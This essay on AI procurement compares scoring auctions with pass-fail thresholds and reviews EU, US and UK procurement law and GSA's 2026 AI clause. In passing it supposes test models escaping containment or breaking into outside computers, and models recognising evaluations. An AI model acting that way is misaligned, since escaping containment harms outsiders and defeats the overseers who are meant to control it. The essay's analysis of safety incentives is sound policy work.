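*Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) compares scoring with an auction in which the buyer sets minimum standards and takes the cheapest bid that meets them. It proves that a buyer always does better with a scoring rule that reflects its true preferences. Because quality is costly, every supplier in the minimum-standards auction offers exactly the minimum. Suppose the minimum safety score is 60, and one developer could reach 80 for an extra £1 million. If each point is worth £100,000 to the buyer, the improvement is worth £2 million, but the developer will not make it, because the higher price would lose it the contract to a cheaper rival. Under a scoring rule, the developer would make the improvement, and the two could share the £1 million gain.

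Asker and Cantillon's result is strong but narrow. It compares scoring with a method that awards no points above the minimum, so it does not count against a buyer that sets a minimum and also scores what lies above it. Their later paper, *Procurement when price and quality matter* (2010), found that scoring also gets the buyer much of the benefit of the best possible method, and that bargaining does less well. The result weakens when suppliers' costs tend to rise and fall together, as they might among developers that use similar safety techniques. *The design of multidimensional auctions* (Branco) showed that in one such case the buyer should first choose a supplier and then negotiate the level of quality.

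### Whether the assumptions hold for catastrophic risk

The proofs assume that a buyer can specify quality in a contract, verify it and enforce it. Highway agencies can do all three with completion dates. A department can specify that test machines must have no route to the internet, but auditors can only partly verify that, and nobody can write a clause for a danger they haven't thought of. Enforcement is harder still, because a contractor can pay for each day a road is late, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe. The buyer would have to penalise the lapse itself, which means finding it before it does any harm.

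Asker and Cantillon warn that a contract covering only some aspects of quality can create perverse incentives. A developer paid by the number of safety tests it runs may move staff to testing from work that earns no points, such as looking for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

The buyer must also know what quality is worth to it. Highway agencies have an estimate of what a day's delay costs drivers. The value of a measure that makes a catastrophe less likely is the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability, and nobody knows that probability well. Suppose an accident would cost £100 billion. If its yearly probability is one in 10,000, a measure that halves it is worth £5 million a year. If the probability is really one in 1,000, the same measure is worth £50 million a year, and a buyer who used the lower estimate in good faith would set the safety weight ten times too low.

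Even a buyer that knew its own valuation perfectly might leave out most of the harm from a containment failure. Asker and Cantillon's proof concerns what is best for the buyer, not for the strangers such a failure would put at risk. Buyers can choose to count harm to others, as the highway agencies do when they charge for delays to drivers. But those drivers vote and pay taxes where the road is, and a private company buying AI has much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

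Percentage weights make the money value of a safety point depend on the size of the contract. Suppose price and safety have equal weight and are each scored out of 100. If the price scale covers a range of £100 million, a safety point is worth £1 million. If the range is £1 million, the point is worth £10,000, even though the developer's test systems are equally dangerous to outsiders in both cases. Many small buyers acting together could give a developer the right incentive, but each would be tempted to leave the cost to the others.

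### What points can achieve

Even where these assumptions fail, scoring still rewards developers for improving beyond the minimum. In the example, raising B's safety score from 80 to 90 would add two points to its total under the 60/20/20 weights, enough to beat A. If the department only required a score of 50, the same improvement would not help B's bid. The incentive lasts as long as the buyer keeps holding tenders and some developer can still do better.

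One buyer's experience suggests that contractors respond to scoring. The buyer replaced price-only auctions with auctions that also scored past performance, using audits of 136 safety and quality parameters. *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Pacini and Spagnolo, 2016) reported that compliance rose from 25 to 80 per cent, with larger gains on parameters that had higher weights. Prices did not change significantly overall. A later version of the study, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023), reported final compliance of 90 per cent. The contractors were mostly starting to meet standards they had previously failed, so the study is better evidence that points improve compliance than that they encourage suppliers to exceed a standard. The buyer introduced the ratings and the scoring together, so points alone might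 have had less effect.

Scoring can also show a buyer what safety costs. When every bidder offers the minimum, the buyer does not learn the price of anything better. Bids at different levels of safety give some indication of that price, although B may charge less than A for reasons unrelated to containment. A buyer can get a clearer answer by asking each developer to quote for several packages, for example with and without an annual independent audit.

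Points are also useful while standards are unsettled. An assessor who can't say how much testing is enough may still be able to say which of two developers tests more thoroughly, and can give partial credit for a method that might prove inadequate. A marking error also usually does less harm under scoring. With a weight of 20 per cent, a safety score that is four points too low takes 0.8 off a bidder's total, whereas the same error would exclude a bidder who should have scored just above a minimum. In a contest as close as the one between A and B, though, an error of more than five points would be enough to change the winner.

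### How points can fail

A safety criterion can appear in the tender documents and still have no effect on the result. If the department weighted safety at 5 per cent and capability at 75 per cent, A would beat B by 85.75 to 78. Even a perfect safety score would raise B only to 79, so a developer that did this calculation would spend on capability rather than safety.

A heavily weighted criterion can still have little influence on the result, because its influence also depends on how widely the scores are spread. The law firm BTO (2016) described a tender with a 75 per cent weight on quality that the lowest-quality bidder won by more than 16 percentage points because the formula magnified differences in price. A criterion also loses influence when assessors give every bidder nearly the same mark for it. In Spelthorne Borough Council's *Table of evaluation scores*, most of the leading bidders'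 answers received 3 or 4 out of 5, and the top three quality totals were 67.9, 68.4 and 73.2. The same three bidders' prices ranged from about £182,000 to £250,000, which the lowest-price formula would convert to scores of 100, 85 and 73. With equal weights, the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores would be about five times as large for price as for quality.

Safety scores are likely to bunch in this way, because assessors who are unsure tend to avoid extreme marks. Suppose the department's assessors gave A 68 for safety and B 72, instead of 50 and 80. A would then win by 79.9 to 75.6 even with a 30 per cent weight on safety, so the extra weight would not have changed the result. The department can reduce bunching by describing in advance what evidence each mark requires. It should also test the formula on plausible bids before publishing it, as the UK government advises.

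Developers will also look for the easiest way to earn points, which is often to write a better document. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* suggests sensible criteria, such as audit readiness, governance structures and strategies for handling known limitations, but a company can describe all of these well while doing little about them. Points will be easier to trust if buyers award them for audit findings, as the buyer in the study of past performance did, and give little credit for promises.

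With any of these repairs, a developer can still make up for a severe risk with a cheaper or more capable product. With weights of 60/20/20, a bidder with full marks for capability and price but zero for safety would total 80 and beat all three developers in the table. Stilger and colleagues accept that a bid with no quality points can win, but they assume the buyer has already rejected every unacceptable bid. In their example, the cheapest copier still works because it has met a long list of minimum requirements. Without such a list, a zero for safety could mean anything from sparse paperwork to models that regularly break into other people's computers.

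A buyer could use a points scale that is steeper at the bottom, so that a bidder loses far more points when its safety rating falls from 50 to 40 than when it falls from 90 to 80. That would discourage the worst practices while still rewarding good ones. But if no advantage in price or capability could justify a lapse, the deduction for it would have to exceed all the points a bidder could gain on other criteria, which would make the scale work as a pass-fail threshold.

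## How pass-fail thresholds work

When a licensing authority or a buyer sets minimum conditions, an applicant must meet every one of them. If sᵢ is the applicant's result on condition i and tᵢ is the minimum, the applicant passes only if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i. Researchers who study exams call this a *conjunctive* rule. Suppose the department requires a safety score of at least 60. Developer A, which won under the 60/20/20 weights, scored 50 and is excluded. The department then chooses between B and C, and B wins by 78 to 73.

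AI policy also uses the word "threshold" for rules that trigger further requirements without refusing anyone approval. Laws use thresholds of computing power to decide which developers they cover, and safety frameworks use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The most widely shared capability threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says that crossing this threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or more safeguards. A licensing authority that wanted to use it as a pass-fail test would have to specify what the safeguards must withstand before a company may release the model.

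### Three gates that look alike

A rule can require that a document exist, that an evaluation take place, or that the developer pass an evaluation. A developer can satisfy each requirement in a different way without becoming any safer, though drafters often treat the three as versions of the same requirement.

A company can satisfy a rule that requires a safety framework by publishing one that postpones the difficult decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a version of Anthropic's framework in which the exact threshold and required safeguards for one group of capabilities "are not clear at present". That was candid and perhaps sensible in a young field, but an authority that checks only whether a framework exists would also have to accept one that left these undefined for every risk.

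If a rule only requires a company to run an evaluation, the company can choose an easy test, make little effort to draw out what the model can do, or release the model despite an alarming result. If the rule requires a pass, the company can train the model on similar tests, submit its best-behaved version, or repeat the test until the model passes.

For containment, the department could ask for a written policy on isolating test machines, a report from outside testers who had tried to break out of them, or a report showing that the testers had failed. If it wrote only that bidders "must have had their containment independently tested", the company with the weak containment would qualify even if the testers had broken out.

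The weaker gates still have uses. A published policy gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and a test result can lead a buyer or an insurer to act even if the regulator doesn't. These gates are also cheap to check. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* describes how successive hurdles save money in hiring, because only applicants who pass the early ones go on to the expensive stages. An authority could likewise reject applicants with no framework before paying for any audits.

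### False refusals and false passes

Assessors make two kinds of mistake, and adding conditions affects each differently. They may reject a developer that meets every condition (a *false refusal*) or admit one that does not (a *false pass*).

Suppose an authority requires developers to meet ten conditions, and its assessors wrongly fail a compliant developer on each one 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a developer that meets all ten passes with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The authority therefore refuses about four in ten of the developers it should license.

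Suppose a developer does not meet one of the ten conditions, and assessors overlook such a failure 20 per cent of the time. The developer must also pass the other nine conditions, so its chance of a licence is 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or about 13 per cent. The fall from 20 to 13 per cent comes entirely from assessors wrongly failing the developer on conditions it meets, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

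Errors are seldom independent. One team may judge every condition from the same documents, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others. If errors were perfectly correlated, an assessor lenient enough to miss a real failing would never wrongly fail the developer on another condition. Then 95 per cent of compliant developers would pass, and so would 20 per cent of those with one real failing. Correlation matters more for developers with several failings. A developer that fails two conditions would pass 2.7 per cent of the time if errors were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

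| Rule | Compliant developer passes | Developer that fails one condition passes |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 95% | 20% |
| Ten conditions, independent errors | 60% | 13% |
| Ten conditions, fully correlated errors | 95% | 20% |
| Ten conditions, independent errors, one retest allowed on each | 98% | 35% |

As the last row shows, a second attempt lets nearly all compliant developers pass, but it almost triples the chance of a false pass. An authority can reduce this increase by requiring evidence that the developer has changed something before a retest.

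When most applicants are compliant, most of those refused may be compliant too. Suppose eight applicants in ten meet every condition and two fail one each. With independent errors and no retests, the authority refuses about five on average, about three of them compliant. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) reports a similar pattern at Heidelberg's medical school, where students had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Using a statistical model of 147 students' results, it estimates that the exams caught 82 per cent of the unqualified students, but that only 36 per cent of the students who failed were unqualified. The school allowed two resits of each exam. If students learned nothing between attempts, more than half of the unqualified would eventually pass.

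Askira Gelman (2009), in *The Asymmetric Nature of Decision Errors in Multi-Criteria, Satisficing Decisions*, ran 12,000 simulations of rules with up to ten conditions. As the number of conditions grew, false refusals became more common and false passes rarer. Askira Gelman therefore advises using few conditions where false refusals are the greater worry and many where false passes are. This fits an older result that Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, attributes to Einhorn, that conjunctive rules suit decisions in which a false pass is harmful. For safety, though, adding conditions is a poor way to prevent false passes. A second, independent inspection of a company's test machines might find an open route to the internet that nine checks of its paperwork would not.

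Möltner and colleagues discuss the better remedy of setting a high pass mark on a first test and giving those who miss it a second test designed to separate the borderline cases. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically expert regulators grant exemptions quickly, though they expect some errors to remain. Developers could also lobby for exemptions.

### Minimum standards, entry and competition

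Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) sets out economists' case for minimum standards, which begins with buyers who cannot judge quality. These buyers will pay only for average quality, so the best sellers, whose costs are highest, leave the market. The average then falls, and the next-best sellers leave too.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a minimum can help. Developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each point of quality costs the developer £1 and is worth £1.50 to buyers, so every sale would be worthwhile. At a price of £100, every developer would offer its product, but average quality would be 50 and buyers would pay only £75. Developers above 75 would then leave, buyers would lower their offers again, and trade would shrink to nothing. With a minimum of 20, the price settles at £60 and developers between 20 and 60 stay. With a minimum of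 about 33, every developer above it stays. Any higher minimum only excludes developers whose products buyers would have valued.

Leland concludes that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best possible remedy. According to Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, they help most when buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price, and quality is cheap to provide. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger changed the assumption about suppliers' costs and found that licensing was no longer always desirable.

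Leland's argument fits AI buyers, who cannot inspect a developer's laboratory. But even a buyer who could see everything might not pay to protect strangers from a containment failure. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that invest in quality and then compete on price. In the model, a minimum standard makes low-quality firms improve, which narrows the quality gap and increases price competition. High-quality firms then improve too, to preserve some of the gap. Prices fall relative to quality, and all consumers gain. The case for a standard is even stronger if the product also protects other people.

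In Asker and Cantillon's auction, by contrast, every supplier offered exactly the minimum, because the buyer paid nothing extra for higher quality. Some of Ronnen's buyers do pay more for higher quality, so a minimum that covers a whole market might raise standards among the leaders, while a tender that takes the cheapest acceptable bid would not. However, Ronnen's leaders improve whatever buyers value, so an AI developer that wanted to stay ahead of its rivals could build a more capable model without improving its containment.

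The benefit also depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard reduces total welfare when firms compete on how much they sell rather than on price. Pezzino modelled three firms competing this way and found that a standard raised average quality but lowered welfare if all three were domestic. AI developers publish prices, but they also commit to computing capacity long in advance, so neither kind of model clearly fits them. A standard that prevented serious harm to people outside the market could be worth some loss of welfare within it.

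### When a fixed limit beats a price

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) examines whether a regulator should order a fixed amount of something, such as clean air, or set a price and let producers decide how much to supply. With perfect information, the two give the same result. But when the regulator is unsure of producers' costs, fixing the quantity leaves the cost uncertain, while fixing the price leaves the quantity uncertain.

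Let q be the amount of safety, B(q) its benefit and C(q) its cost. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of an extra unit. C″ measures how fast that cost rises as q grows, and B″, which is negative, measures how fast the benefit of an extra unit falls. A fixed quantity is better when that benefit falls faster than the cost rises.

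Suppose each unit of safety costs £1 million more than the last and brings £3 million less benefit, and the regulator's estimate of the cost per unit is typically off by £2 million. Then Δ = 4 × (−3)/2 + 4/2 = −4, so a price does £4 million worse than a fixed quantity on average. When safety costs £2 million a unit more than expected, developers facing a fixed price supply two fewer units, and society loses more in benefits than it saves in costs. If the benefit fell by only £0.5 million a unit, Δ would be +1, and a price would do better because it lets developers cut back when safety is expensive.

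Weitzman's examples of steep harm include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Containment may be similar, because closing nine of ten routes out of a test system achieves little if the model can find the tenth. Extra hours of testing by outside experts probably bring gradually smaller returns, so they suit scoring better.

Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, so not knowing the probability of a catastrophe is not by itself an argument for a fixed limit. But if the models that are hardest to contain would also do the most harm by escaping, developers facing a price would cut back on containment where it mattered most. Weitzman shows that this kind of link favours a fixed quantity. Prices gain an advantage when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because those with low costs then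 produce more of the total. Frontier AI, by contrast, has few developers, and they use similar methods. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the criterion to jurisdictions that each choose their own instrument.

A score weight loosely resembles a price in Weitzman's model, since it offers a fixed reward for each safety point, and a threshold resembles a quantity. But Weitzman's producers sell every unit, whereas a developer that loses a tender earns nothing for its safety points. Weitzman also assumes that producers deliver the quantity the regulator orders, whereas a developer that cannot reach a threshold supplies nothing and one that can is free to exceed it. A threshold with frequent false passes also gives much weaker control than Weitzman assumes. He pointed out that a pass-fail check is sometimes the only affordable measurement. For example, it is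 hard to record how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but much easier to see whether the operator has adopted a particular technology.

### Who sets the threshold, and how it ages

In aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this numerical limit with frontier AI, where developers mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of AI thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), and anyone who sets a threshold has to rely heavily on judgement.

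Developers know their models best, but they also bear the burden of a strict limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes developers' thresholds as ad hoc, little justified, and inconsistent even in the kinds of risk they cover. It proposes common thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, but offers them as a method of comparison, not a finished set of validated limits.

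An industry body can bring its members' thresholds closer together. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members agree on the threshold for helping non-experts with biological weapons, but they all qualify the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without agreeing what those words mean. Leland predicted that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, whereas critics of AI standards complain that they are too weak. Established AI companies might make standards too high in some ways and too weak in others, by favouring expensive paperwork that keeps newcomers out and resisting any test that might delay their own releases.

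Governments are better placed than developers to consider harm to outsiders, but they know less about the models. They have mostly used computing power to decide whom to regulate because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains, a model's capabilities often become known only after training or even release. The EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using computing power alone. It describes thresholds based on risk evaluations as promising but notes practical problems.

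Weitzman remarked that an executive agency can adjust its rules more flexibly than a legislature but may give in more easily to special interests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals to consult the public, for example through panels drawn from different groups.

Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as models improve. In May 2025, OpenAI compared the help a model gave with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compared it with the online resources of 2023. Amazon and Meta compared their models with whatever was publicly available at the time. A moving baseline like this can hide a large increase. If each new model makes a novice 10 per cent more capable than the last, no single release looks significant, but seven releases nearly double what the novice can do. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but eventually every new model will exceed it, and it will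 no longer distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

Containment standards also become outdated. The department wants a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and such a model is also better at escaping a test system. A standard written for earlier models may be too weak to contain it. Weitzman observed that everyone has to live with the consequences of an order until someone revises it. A threshold should therefore have a review date, even though this makes developers less certain about what they will have to meet.

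### When the assessor misses its deadline

A rule that requires approval before release also needs a default for when the assessor misses its deadline. If the developer may then release its model, the rule in practice requires only that nobody objects in time. If the developer must keep waiting, it bears the consequences of the assessor's delay.

Suppose the authority with ten conditions and independent errors completes only 70 per cent of its reviews on time, whatever the quality of the applicant. If developers may release a model when its review is unfinished, a developer that fails one condition can release 39 per cent of the time instead of 13, because it passes 13 per cent of finished reviews and can release whenever the review is late. If developers must wait for the review, that developer's chance of approval by the deadline falls to 9 per cent, but a compliant developer's falls from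 60 per cent to 42.

The default also affects how developers, governments and assessors behave. If delay leads to release, a developer gains by submitting a confusing file late, and a government can weaken the rule by cutting the assessor's staff, without repealing it. The authority can protect itself by starting the review period only when the file is complete, but if it alone decides what counts as complete, it can hold a model indefinitely. If delay leads to a hold, the assessor has little incentive to hurry and can block a company it dislikes without giving a reason that a court could examine.

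Holding release until the review ends is the safer default where the possible harm is severe and irreversible, provided that the authority has enough staff and the developer can appeal the delay. An intermediate rule could allow release to a small group of known users in the meantime. That would limit the developer's losses, but it would not address the risk that a model escapes while still inside the company. Legislators have chosen different defaults in the bills now before them. In procurement, the buyer's timetable has a similar effect, because a department that needs a contract by a certain date may accept a developer's word for whatever it hasn't had time to check.

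### The case for thresholds and the objections

Supporters of pass-fail thresholds want to rule out trade-offs that nobody should make on behalf of strangers. *What Could Justify Occupational Licensing Requirements?* similarly defends licensing for some professions on the ground that, without a minimum level of quality, the effects on society would be unacceptable. A threshold also gives the developer a clear duty. Its engineers can check whether the test machines have a route to the internet without guessing how many points a rival will earn for capability. Finally, a threshold treats companies alike, since a famous developer that leaves the route open fails just as an unknown one would.

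Developers still gain nothing in a tender by exceeding a minimum, which is the weakness that Asker and Cantillon identified. A buyer that wants more than the minimum will usually have to reward it separately.

Governments may also set the minimum low to avoid excluding a company they depend on. If only one developer's model can do what a defence ministry needs, officials will be tempted to lower the requirement or waive it. They would face the same pressure under scoring, where they could reduce the weight given to safety. A published threshold makes such concessions easier to see, provided the government must also publish its waivers.

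The cost of proving compliance falls hardest on new entrants. A $1 million audit takes 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 5 per cent of a $20 million one. An authority can exempt small companies or pay for their audits. Exemptions are risky because a small company can build a dangerous model. A size threshold can also cover companies it doesn't need to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that thresholds based on the developer may bring in large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI.

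Critics are right that a numerical minimum can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that any single evaluation can settle whether a model has crossed its biological threshold. These concerns weigh against making a rough safety grade a pass-fail requirement, but much less against requiring conditions that an assessor can check as facts.

A threshold also gives great power to whoever interprets it, because an official who dislikes a company can rule that it failed a vaguely worded condition. But the lack of an agreed threshold didn't protect Anthropic from the American order of June 2026. Precise conditions, written reasons and a prompt appeal would make this power harder to abuse, though a government determined to punish a company could still write conditions aimed at it.

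## What procurement law allows and what AI buyers now require

The department in the example wants to count a bidder's laboratory practices against it, but public buyers can use only the criteria that procurement law permits. The law treats facts about the bidder, such as its finances, differently from facts about the offer, such as the accuracy of the model the bidder would supply. Safety practices are harder to classify because they shape the product, but the developer carries them out in its own laboratory, often before the tender exists.

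Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A buyer could treat secure storage of the weights as a sign that the company is competent, as a feature of the model it is buying, or as something the company must maintain throughout the contract.

### European Union law

Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, separates *selection criteria*, which determine who may compete, from *award criteria*, which determine who wins. Article 58 limits selection criteria to a bidder's right to practise its trade, its finances, and its technical and professional ability. The buyer may require only what the contract needs, and the requirements must be proportionate to the contract. Article 67 requires award criteria to be linked to the contract's subject matter.

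The EU's Court of Justice applied the distinction strictly in *Lianakis* (2008). A Greek municipality had scored bidders for a planning study on their experience, staff and equipment. The court held that these concerned the bidders' ability to do the work and could not serve as award criteria. In *Ambisig* (2015), it allowed a Portuguese buyer of training and consultancy to give points for the team a bidder proposed, because the quality of such services depends on the people who provide them. Article 67 now contains a similar rule. The department could therefore score the engineers who would secure its installation of the model, but not the developer's general experience in security.

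Award criteria can also cover how a supplier makes its product. In a 2012 case about a Dutch province's coffee machines, the court accepted that a buyer could give points for fair-trade coffee, although fair trade concerns the growers' terms rather than the coffee itself. Article 67 now expressly includes production processes that leave no trace in the product. This helps the department because it lets a buyer reward a supplier for protecting people outside the contract.

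Recital 97 of the directive excludes criteria about "general corporate policy", so a buyer may not, for example, require bidders to have a corporate social responsibility policy. A company-wide safety framework looks much like a general corporate policy. The department could probably give points for how a developer stores the weights of the model on offer, since storage is part of producing and supplying that model. Points for how it stores its other models would be much harder to defend. Similarly, the first company's containment failures bear on the offer only if they involved the model it is now offering. Otherwise, the department would have to treat them as a fact about the bidder.

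The directive lets buyers protect outsiders only through requirements linked to the contract, so to make secure storage a selection criterion, the department would have to show that the contract needs it. If it were buying a model to search government networks for flaws, it could argue that anyone who stole the model could use it to find the same flaws. A ministry buying the same model to translate leaflets would have a weaker argument, although the theft would be just as dangerous to everyone else.

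For complex products, the directive also lets an official body check a supplier's technical capacity and quality controls on the buyer's behalf. A buyer may exclude a company for grave professional misconduct, usually for no more than three years after the event. The company can avoid exclusion by compensating for the harm, cooperating with investigators and taking measures to prevent a repeat. A developer whose models broke into outside computers might be excluded under this rule, though the buyer would have to prove that the break-in was misconduct, not an accident.

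The law lets buyers combine points with minimum scores. In *Montte* (2018), a Basque music school excluded bids that fell below a minimum score for technical quality before it compared prices. The court allowed this, even though such a rule can leave few bids. The department's minimum safety score of 60 would work the same way. The European Commission put a new procurement law on its 2026 work programme, but the 2014 directive applies until a replacement takes effect.

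### United States federal law

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, is in the middle of an overhaul. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) quotes a 2025 executive order that says the regulation should contain only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". Agencies have applied the new text through *class deviations*, agency-wide departures from the published regulation, and formal rulemaking has only begun, according to GRSM's *July 2026 Government Contracts Legal Update and Podcast* (2026). The new part on contractor qualifications has applied at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, since 3 November 2025. The underlying statutes have not changed, so they are the safest guide to what a buyer can do.

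Before awarding a contract, an official must judge whether the chosen bidder is *responsible*, which is a pass-fail test. The statutory definition covers adequate finances, a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics, and the organisation, controls, skills and facilities that the work requires. It is so general that officials might easily disagree about whether a developer with badly guarded servers has the necessary controls. A buyer can be more exact by putting a specific and objective standard for bidders in the solicitation, such as independent certification of the servers that hold the model weights. The Government Accountability Office, which hears bidders' protests, reviews complaints that a winner did not meet such a standard, but it seldom reviews general findings of responsibility.

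A company refused on this ground has several protections. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) instructs GSA officials to give the company written reasons so that it can correct the problem. Officials should also avoid rejecting a company repeatedly on the same past-performance information, because that could amount to banning it without following the procedures for a ban. If the company is small, the Small Business Administration can overrule the refusal by certifying that the company can do the work.

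Agencies mostly use one of two methods to choose among bidders. In a *best-value trade-off*, the buyer may pay more for a better offer. The solicitation must by statute list the significant factors and indicate whether those other than price matter more than price, about as much or less. Numerical weights are optional. Officials often rate bids in words and then explain in writing why an advantage is worth the higher price, so a trade-off is compensatory without being a weighted sum. Experience and past performance can also count, unlike in the EU after *Lianakis*. The department could give credit for secure storage or a clean record of containment, as long as it announced the factor in advance.

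Under *lowest price technically acceptable*, the buyer takes the cheapest bid that meets its minimum requirements, much as in Asker and Cantillon's minimum-standards auction. Congress has told civilian agencies to avoid the method, as far as practicable, for information technology and cybersecurity services. An agency may use it only if, among other conditions, it would get little or no value from a bid that exceeded the minimum. A buyer that valued extra security could hardly meet that condition.

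American law also allows more conditions on a contractor's general conduct than EU law does. In March 2026 an executive order established that agencies should not do business with companies that engage in what it calls racially discriminatory diversity, equity and inclusion activities, and GSA carried it out by amending its text on contractor qualifications, among other parts. EU law would probably treat most conditions of that kind as corporate policy. A president could use a similar order to make federal suppliers meet company-wide standards for guarding model weights, although companies might challenge it in court.

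### The UK Procurement Act 2023

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, covers most public buyers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Section 22 permits *conditions of participation*, which are pass-fail and must be a proportionate way of ensuring that suppliers can perform the contract. Section 23 requires award criteria to relate to the contract's subject matter and to be clear, measurable and specific. The buyer must also state whether failing any award criterion disqualifies a bid, so the Act provides for combining points with minimum scores.

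The department could make a minimum standard of secure storage a condition of participation if the contract depended on it, and give points for storage that exceeds the minimum. The condition would need careful wording, since a phrase like "robust security culture" is neither measurable nor specific. The department could also add a duty that lasts for the life of the contract. For contracts above £5 million, buyers must generally publish at least three performance indicators, assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the results. Poor performance on one contract can be a ground for exclusion from later ones.

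| | Secure storage as a condition on the bidder | Secure storage as a source of points |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed if the contract needs it | Probably allowed for the model on offer, not for the company's other models |
| US federal | Allowed through a finding on responsibility or a stated standard | Allowed in a trade-off; no credit above the minimum where the lowest acceptable price wins |
| UK | Allowed if proportionate to the contract | Allowed if related to the subject matter, clear and measurable |

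All three systems would let a buyer require secure storage or award points for it. So far, buyers have mostly asked AI companies for other things.

### The GSA clause from March to October 2026

GSA's new contract clause on AI is the clearest example because it went through three published versions in seven months. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) gives that dispute as background. The March version would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the developer's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the developer to retrain the model.

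These two terms could have put a supplier in breach of contract for keeping some safety practices, such as its model's refusals and limits on use. The draft also required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow two *unbiased AI principles*, truthfulness and political neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma to avoid. It banned foreign AI components altogether.

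*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares this draft with the revision of 17 June. GSA removed the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, and limited the government's use to each contract's purposes. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to maximise the use of American models. The neutrality rule became stricter, because contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, regardless of their commercial efforts. GSA also extended the clause from its schedule contracts, which are pre-negotiated deals listed in a catalogue, to all its contracts in which a language model processes government data.

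On 28 September, GSA issued the text now in force, which took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of that model. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced the neutrality rules with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not include the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals among the changes it describes.

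| Term | March draft | June revision | Text in force | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use for any lawful purpose | Required | Removed | No reported return | Continuing duty, in March only |
| No refusals under the developer's policies | Required | Removed | No reported return | Continuing duty, in March only |
| Unbiased outputs | Commercial efforts | Contractor must ensure them | Reasonable efforts on accuracy and objectivity | Continuing duty |
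| Foreign AI | Banned | Maximise use of American models | Maximise use of American systems | Threshold in March, continuing duty since |
| Government tests of the system | At any time | At any time | Government keeps the right, including for safety | Continuing duty, no pass mark |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time | Power of the buyer |
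| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within 7 days | Within 7 days, with some flexibility | Within 7 days | Continuing duty |
| Notice of security incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, if government data may be affected | Continuing duty |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order | Sanction |

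Nothing in the table earns points, and only the original ban on foreign AI sets a threshold for the developer or its model. In practice, the only entry condition is being willing to accept the clause. That condition puts some pressure on companies already on the schedule. GSA planned to add the clause to their existing contracts through an update scheduled for 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), writing about an earlier planned update, explained that contractors have 60 days to accept such a change and that GSA can decline to renew the contracts of those who don't.

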